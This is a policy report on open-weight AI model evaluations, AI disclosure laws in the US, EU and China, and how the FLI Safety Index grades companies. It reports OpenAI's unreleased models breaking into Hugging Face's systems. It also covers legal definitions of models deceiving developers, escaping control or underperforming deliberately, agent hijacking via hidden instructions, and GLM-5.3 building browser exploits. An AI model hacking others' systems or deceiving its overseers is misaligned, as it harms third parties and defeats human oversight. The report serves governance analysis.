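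Z.ai's licence offers little protection against attackers. A company must pass a security review only if it has more than $10 billion in yearly revenue and wants to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. Z.ai conceded it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Five hundred model cards

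Most open-weight models are much less capable than GLM-5.3, and their model cards are usually the only safety information users get. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched each card for safety terms, using categories from NIST, and recorded whether the model had a licence and an acceptable use policy (a list of forbidden uses).

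Nearly all the models (498) had a card, and 376 had some safety-specific content. Only 106 had an acceptable use policy. The most common safety topic was information security, which appeared in 288 cards. Weapons-related terms appeared in 256 and terms about harmful bias in 183.

The amount of safety information in model cards depended much more on the developer than on the model's popularity. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation, which suggests that users are not putting much pressure on developers to document safety.

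However, counting words is a crude way to measure disclosure. A developer can score a point by writing in a model's card that it "may generate harmful content", without describing a single test. Meta does well on this measure despite its thin account of Llama 4's weapons tests. Developers also tend to reuse text across a family of models, which would make each company look more consistent than if it wrote each card separately. The study is good evidence that documentation varies by company, but not of which company tests best.

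Chae and colleagues also found that licences often undermine the rules on use. About 61 percent of the models had permissive open-source licences, which let people use a model for almost anything. Alibaba has a separate usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards and licences don't mention it. It is hard to hold users to a policy they never see, and developers of open weights usually can't detect violations anyway.

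The researchers propose a standard safety card that would cover where a model's training data came from, which other models shaped its behaviour, and how it behaved under realistic attempts at misuse. Disclosing the other models matters because many developers train on the output of other companies' models, and their users can't tell whether a refusal habit or a flaw came from one of those models.

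### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has become the main public source of independent results on Chinese open models. It evaluated several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking that November. In 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

CAISI downloaded the GLM-5.2 weights and ran them on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics. It combined the results with item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. On the resulting scale, a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the lower-scoring model solves it half the time, the other would solve it about 91 percent of the time.

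CAISI then looked for the closed American model with the most similar ability and compared release dates. UK AISI and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made similar comparisons. Barry works at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| Open-weight model | Tester and subject | Similar closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | 8 months |
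| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, cyber | Closed frontier at that time | 6 to 7 months |

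The CAISI figures for DeepSeek come from reports by Digital Watch (*DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*) and Digital Today.

UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. They released their findings on 23 July 2026, and Moonshot published the weights four days later, on 27 July (闫, 2026, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*). Testing before release is much better than testing afterwards, because Moonshot could still have held the weights back.

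The institutes used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers, which they estimate would take a human expert 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, which the best models achieved on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

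An average of 17 steps can understate the risk, because an attacker who can retry needs only one success. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. But the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the real chance against a well-protected company would be lower.

### Objections to the tests

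The available evidence doesn't strongly support the suspicion that CAISI makes Chinese models look worse. The suspicion is reasonable, since CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in the success of American companies. However, UK AISI compared GLM-5.2 to the same Claude model in its short cyber tasks, although the two institutes work together and are not fully independent. CAISI also reproduced some of Z.ai's own scores and used the company's preferred prompt for mathematics, without which GLM-5.2 would have scored 5 to 10 percent lower. It praised GLM-5.2 for resisting agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take over an AI agent. None of the public attacks CAISI tried succeeded.

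The choice of benchmarks matters more than any bias of this kind. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test, it scored 41.7 percent, compared with 60.7 for Opus 4.8. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Unpublished tests are harder to prepare for, so they are probably fairer, but Z.ai can't check them.

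CAISI also tested American models with some safeguards switched off, while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept its built-in refusals. This could lower GLM-5.2's score, but the model rarely refuses this kind of work, so the effect on cyber results is probably small.

The results for Kimi K3 need the most caution. Its overall cyber estimate comes from ExploitBench alone because of how the institutes had to run the model, and they call their assessment preliminary.

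Biology is the weakest part of all these evaluations. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested. But CAISI's test didn't measure whether the answers were correct. A model that gives detailed but wrong instructions would look more dangerous on this test than one that gives a short, correct answer.

### How well the case for openness holds up

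Supporters of open weights argue that anyone can test the models, and the testing of GLM-5.3 supports their argument. Within nine weeks of the release of its weights, CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular, Epoch AI and Japan's AI Safety Institute had all published results. The Japanese institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). None of the five needed Z.ai to approve its findings. Outsiders have rarely had this much freedom with a closed model, and researchers can repeat these tests years later on the same weights.

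But most of the testing came too late to affect the release. If an outside tester finds a serious danger in a closed model, the developer can withdraw the model or add a filter. Z.ai could do neither for copies people had already downloaded. Testing before the weights come out, as with Kimi K3, avoids this problem and keeps much of the benefit.

Open models can also help defenders. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because the safeguards on American models had stopped those models from helping. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue is probably right about victims like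 Hugging Face, which has security staff who can run a large model, and Papadatos is probably right about the many hospitals that lack such staff.

The third argument is that open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare. The length of the lag depends on the measure. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated the gap in cyber ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI found an average gap in overall ability of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. The cyber gap may have narrowed, but these figures don't show that open models are steadily catching up in general.

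A gap of several months helps as long as defenders use the time. But the gap compares what models can do with similar effort, and open models are much cheaper. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Claude. Extra attempts help with steps the model completes occasionally, but not with steps it can't do at all.

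A model behind the frontier can still be good enough to cause serious harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 used fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. It used them to build working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 apiece. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Browser makers would need to deliver fixes faster to protect people from such attacks, because better closed models don't protect them.

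Governments have not settled how to weigh these benefits and risks. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly leave out open ones, and China's leaders want both openness and control (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

For cyberattacks, the lag gives defenders a chance to respond, and repeated public tests show roughly how long they have. Protection is much weaker in biology. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, and nobody has published a test in which a leading 2026 open model was trained to be as dangerous as possible in biology. Software companies can fix a flaw after an attack, but there's no comparably quick fix for a pandemic. Developers should therefore run that test before they publish the weights of their most capable models, as OpenAI did with a much weaker model.

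## What the law makes developers disclose in the United States, Europe and China

No government explicitly requires developers to train a model to be as dangerous as possible before releasing its weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The European Union comes closest, because the code of practice under its AI Act asks companies to match the effort real attackers could make when testing models. American states mostly require companies to publish their own safety rules and follow them. Chinese regulators review AI services before the public can use them, but mainly for forbidden or harmful content.

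| Law | In force | What the public sees | What only officials see | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework; summary of risk tests for each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
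| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in California | As in New York |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Summary of training data; sometimes summaries of safety documents | Full safety framework, model reports and incident reports | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
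| China, generative AI measures | August 2023 | Names of approved services and their providers | Security assessment and test materials | Suspension of the service |

### Three similar American laws

New York's lawmakers rewrote the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), and the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois enacted its own frontier AI safety law in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country.

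All three laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties fall on "large" developers, whose yearly revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The threshold is high. A common estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek V3, from late 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one-thirtieth of the threshold. Later models use more computing power, and the laws also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but an efficient developer could build a very capable model and stay below the threshold.

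The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. None of the definitions mentions automated AI research, so a company has to cover it only where it could lead to one of these outcomes.

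New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) excludes information that people can already find from catastrophic risk only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". Illinois uses the same words. A developer therefore can't dismiss a model's advice on weapons because a rival's chatbot gives the same advice, though the marginal-risk argument for open weights would allow this.

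### What American developers must publish

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires companies to publish two main documents. The first is a safety framework that describes how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and manages risks from internal use of its models. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

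The second is a transparency report, due by the time a new model is released. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. A system card can serve as this report, so the first transparency reports under SB 53 were the cards that companies published with new models from January 2026. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 are examples.

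Google's delay in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's six-week delay for Grok 4 broke no American disclosure law in 2025. Now that there is a legal deadline, a large developer that published the card for a new frontier model that late would risk a penalty. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 because it decided the model wasn't at the frontier. Today it couldn't skip a card for that reason if a model had used enough computing power to meet the legal definition of a frontier model.

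None of the three states prescribes a test, a number of attempts or a level of elicitation. A company has to disclose how far outsiders were involved, but it could lawfully report that they weren't involved at all. It can also redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 called the bill "a very light-touch approach".

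The most demanding rule requires a company to comply with its own framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for models with High cyber capability, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

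This rule gives companies' published promises legal force, which they lacked before 2026. The rule also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework for the California law, so reading its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy alone isn't enough to know what it has legally promised.

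### What only state officials see

System cards contain little about models that companies use internally. The three state laws partly address this by requiring large developers to send officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are not public and are due every three months by default. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule on its own, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the change.

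Companies must also report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public will learn about incidents only from anonymised yearly reports. California's emergency services office must begin publishing these by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York's reports begin in 2028 and those in Illinois by 2029.

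The first serious test of these definitions showed that an AI system can break into another company's computers without triggering a report. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's unreleased models. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

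Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, told Pho that narrowing the law had been a mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it. Developers should have to report incidents to officials even when nobody is hurt, because near misses would let regulators learn about a danger before it kills anyone. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

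New York can fix some gaps without passing another law. Its Department of Financial Services will have an office for the RAISE Act, funded by the large developers, that may consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as requiring more information after an incident.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

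The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

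An Illinois audit would settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex better than an argument between a watchdog and a press office, because the auditor could read the internal records. But the audit tests compliance, not safety, so a company with weak thresholds could pass by following them.

The state's own access is also limited. The attorney general and the emergency management agency can ask for the audit report, but the developer may still redact what the law permits. The auditor may therefore know about a problem that the developer can lawfully withhold from officials, for example by redacting the details as a trade secret.

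The penalties are small for companies of this size. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier version of the law, set them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, the same as in New York. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers the share is far smaller. Damage to a company's reputation probably matters more, but it depends on officials or auditors making the violation public.

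### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Congress would have to override these laws or a court would have to strike them down.

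Congress has several proposals but has not passed any of them:

- **The Great American AI Act,** a House draft from June 2026, would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- **The FRONTIER Act,** which two of the same draft's sponsors introduced on 23 July, would require model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Capitol Releases carried the sponsors' explanation that one national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending.
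- **A Senate draft** from September would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while also overriding state laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.

Overriding state laws would not necessarily weaken disclosure. The FRONTIER Act would extend outside audits nationwide, and the Senate draft would give officials a power that no state law gives them. The worst result for disclosure would be a law that cancelled the state duties before any federal replacement took effect. To avoid a weaker substitute, Illinois will let companies comply through a federal law instead of its own only if the federal law also requires independent audits. That condition would not protect the Illinois law if Congress overrode it outright.

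### The European Union's confidential reports

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market wherever their developers are based. Most developers must keep technical documentation for officials, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose a "systemic risk".

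The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk when its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then test the model, including adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act is stricter than the American state laws because it requires developers to do this work as well as describe it.

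The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy covers almost the same four.

The Code also addresses several weaknesses that outsiders found in voluntary testing. Elicitation must be at least state of the art, reduce the chance that a model deceives its testers or deliberately underperforms, and match what real attackers could do. For an open-weight model, that seems to require fine-tuning, which an attacker can easily do. Signatories must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for evaluators and found none.

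The developer describes all this in a model report and sends it to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release. In some cases, the developer may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. Incident reports are due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Very little of this has to reach the public. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may therefore know far more about a model than its users do. This keeps dangerous details confidential, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether a confidential report is thorough.

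Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the Code went beyond the EU AI Act. Meta must still meet the Act's requirements, but because the Code is voluntary, it can show compliance in another way. None of the Chinese companies compared here was among the original signatories.

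The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine developers, demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, restrict or withdraw the model. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude research and internal use. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots.

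The company submits its assessment, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and information about its training data. Officials may also test the service. The regulator then publishes the approved service's name, its provider and some registration details. By the end of March 2025, it had listed 346 services. The regulator does not publish the test results, and companies don't have to publish them either.

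This is why so much Chinese testing is unpublished. A company without a system card may still have given the regulator a large file on its model. However, an approval doesn't show that anyone tested the model for catastrophic risks, because the required tests mostly cover other subjects.

The main standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally voluntary (the T marks a recommended standard), but it supports the filing process, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. It lists 31 risks in five groups, including political content, discrimination, commercial violations, breaches of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive services.

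The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions that it should refuse. These rules are more exact than anything in the American laws. But a service could pass with 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions, which may be tolerable if the answers are offensive remarks but would be far too many if they are usable instructions for a biological weapon.

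China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025 under the internet regulator's guidance, covers the main frontier risks, including loss of human control, help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the spread of flaws through open models. It is not legally binding and has no capability thresholds that would stop a release. Chinese officials have not required companies to publish tests for these risks.

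The measures also don't clearly cover a developer that only releases weights for download. A company that uses those weights to offer a public service in China would need to file, but by then the model is already available worldwide.

### Voluntary work on frontier risks in China

Some Chinese organisations have done much more than these rules require. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Its "yellow lines" serve as early warnings and its "red lines" mark risks that developers should not accept, much like the alert and critical levels in some Western frameworks.

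The same month, the laboratory applied the framework to Chinese and foreign models in seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research.

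These results are too old to describe current models, particularly in cybersecurity, but they show that Chinese researchers could run and publish such tests under Chinese law. The law therefore doesn't explain why Alibaba and DeepSeek published nothing comparable for their June 2026 flagships. In December 2024, many of the companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, had also signed a Chinese industry alliance's safety commitments, which included testing their models and being more transparent.

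### Law or company choice?

Mistral is based in Europe, the region with the strictest law, yet it reported no weapons or cyber tests for Mistral Large 3. At first sight, this suggests that the law has little effect on what developers disclose. The Future of Life Institute called the company's last-place ranking a "European dissonance".

But Mistral's silence may be lawful. Mistral Large 3 has 41 billion active parameters, so by the estimate above it would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That's nearly three times what DeepSeek V3 used, and Mistral hasn't published its token count. If the model is below the threshold, its open licence also exempts it from most of the documentation duties. If it's above, Mistral must give the AI Office a full report but doesn't necessarily have to publish it. The case shows that a strict law can leave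 the public with very little to read, not that it fails to produce testing.

xAI and Anthropic make a better comparison, because both are large Californian developers under SB 53 and both signed the Code's safety chapter. Anthropic publishes long system cards and separate risk reports, while xAI's card for Grok 4.1 assigned no risk tier and named no external evaluators. The law can't explain this difference. Part of it may reflect Anthropic's more capable models, which give the company more risks to discuss, but xAI could have named a tier or an evaluator for a weaker model too.

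Anthropic published its long system card for the Claude 4 models in May 2025, when no law required it to. This was months before California passed SB 53 and before the EU's duties took effect.

Law seems to have more effect on companies that would otherwise disclose little. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. After SB 53 took effect, Meta also reported much more fully on Muse Spark than it had on Llama 4, but by then it had stopped releasing its flagship model's weights, so the change can't be attributed to the law alone.

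Chinese companies also differ from one another, though the same national law applies to them all. Z.ai answered the institute's survey and delayed the GLM-5.3 weights for safety tests, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not answer the survey. DeepSeek's later outside assessment and the risk policy that soon disappeared from its website were also voluntary. Under California's law, a large developer that removed its framework without replacing it would risk a penalty of up to $1 million.

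## How company safety ratings are made

Because the law leaves companies so much choice, several organisations grade what they do and publish rankings. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to give companies letter grades on many aspects of safety. SaferAI scores the text of companies' safety frameworks, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index counts how many facts each company makes public.

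### The evidence behind the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest of the company safety ratings. The Summer 2026 edition, from July, compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. It was still the latest edition on the institute's website in early December.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation, uplift trials, outside testing |
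| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company's policy identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling far more capable AI, monitoring of internal use, safety research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
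| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, lobbying |

Some indicators are simple facts, such as whether a company signed the European Union's code of practice or answered the institute's own survey. Others, such as the quality of a plan for existential safety, depend almost entirely on judgement.

The institute's staff collect most of the evidence from system cards, research papers, company policies, interviews and news reports. They also use other groups' work. SaferAI, for example, supplied its list of indicators for safety frameworks and the evidence behind its own ratings, but the institute's reviewers decided the grades.

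The institute sent companies a 35-question survey on 20 April 2026 to fill gaps in the public record. Nearly half the questions were about whistleblowing, and most of the rest covered external testing, internal deployment and safety practices. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

The grades use evidence up to 3 June, so they don't reflect the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, Z.ai's decision to delay releasing the GLM-5.3 weights, or the outside assessment that DeepSeek commissioned.

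### How the panel reaches a grade

Seven reviewers graded the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford; Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University of China; and Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode. The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest.

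All the reviewers received the same evidence, along with background on Chinese regulation and on the disclosure laws in Europe and three American states. The institute wanted to stop them from judging Chinese companies by Western publishing habits. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise, so some domains had fewer than seven graders. They graded against fixed standards rather than on a curve, so every company could fail.

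The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so reviewers could differ widely in how much they marked a company down for having no uplift trial. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

To combine the grades, the institute turns letters into numbers on the scale that American universities use. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. It then takes two averages:

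domain score = average of the reviewers' grades in that domain

overall score = average of the six domain scores

For example, if four reviewers gave a company B-, C+, C+ and C in a domain, its domain score would be (2.7 + 2.3 + 2.3 + 2.0)/4, or 2.325.

The second average gives every domain the same weight, however many indicators it has. Whistleblowing accounts for three of the four governance indicators, so if reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, it would make up 12.5 percent of the overall score. Dangerous capability evaluations, one of six risk assessment indicators, would make up only 2.8 percent. Reviewers can weight indicators unequally, but they can't make a domain count for more than a sixth of the overall score.

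### The grades for summer 2026

These are the full grades from the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
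| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic earned its best grade for information sharing. It was the only one of the nine companies to publish both a description of how its models should behave and its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. OpenAI published only such a description, and xAI published only some of its prompts.

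Companies received their worst grades for existential safety, and six of them failed. Reviewers thought that even the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy" for much more capable AI, and gave them credit mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers.

An overall grade also reflects problems that have little to do with weapons or runaway AI. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images of minors on a large scale. They marked Meta down partly over children's safety, including a jury finding that cost it $375 million. Anthropic got the highest grade for current harms, but reviewers objected to some of its military work. These problems are serious and belong in an index of company conduct, but the risk assessment column is a better guide than the overall grade to how well a company tests for catastrophic risks.

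### Why the letters do not add up

Averaging the published letter grades does not reproduce the institute's overall scores. Anthropic's grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but the institute reports 2.66. OpenAI's grades average 2.10, and the institute reports 2.28.

The domain letters are rounded versions of the domain scores, and the institute averages the scores before rounding. It seems to round down. It gives Anthropic's 2.66 a C+ (2.3), although the score is much closer to a B- (2.7), and all nine overall grades in the table fit this pattern. A domain score of 2.69 would therefore appear as a C+, and someone working from the letter would count it as 2.3.

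Rounding down also explains why all the reported scores are higher than the averages of the letter grades. If the institute rounds domain scores in the same way, Anthropic's six letter grades fit any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90, and OpenAI's fit any from 2.10 to just under 2.45. Both companies' reported scores fall within those ranges.

The second column below gives the average of each company's published letter grades. The December scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

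| Company | Average of letters | Reported score, July 2026 | Reported score, December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | 2.67 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 2.31 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | 2.08 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.10 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | 1.12 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.98 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | 1.17 | −0.52 |
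| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | 1.02 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | Not graded | n/a |

An F covers the widest range of scores, from 0 to just under 0.7, so the letter grades can seem to contradict the ranking. Z.ai ranks one place above Alibaba Cloud, by 0.01, although Alibaba's letter grades are the same in five domains and better in governance. Z.ai must have had higher unrounded scores somewhere, but the table doesn't show where. Similarly, the institute says that OpenAI leads on risk assessment, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind also received a C+.

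The institute's report gives OpenAI's overall grade as a C in the table and a C+ in the text. The C fits the rounding, since a C+ starts at 2.3, and Axios also reported a C.

### What changed after December 2025

Meta was the only company whose score rose. It moved from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. DeepSeek's score fell slightly more than xAI's, but DeepSeek already ranked lower and lost only one place.

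In the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta's grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C-, and its grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+. Meta had published a fuller framework, and it answered the index's survey, which it had not done for the December edition. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer the survey, and its rating fell. Answering counts as an indicator and gives reviewers more evidence, so whether a company answered probably affected both ratings. The missing response can't explain all of xAI's decline, since the reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

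The leaders' overall scores barely moved, but their scores in individual domains changed more. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ on risk assessment, where reviewers criticized the lack of uplift trials. Both also slipped on information sharing but improved slightly on current harms and existential safety. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic led every domain in December. By July, OpenAI had taken the lead in risk assessment.

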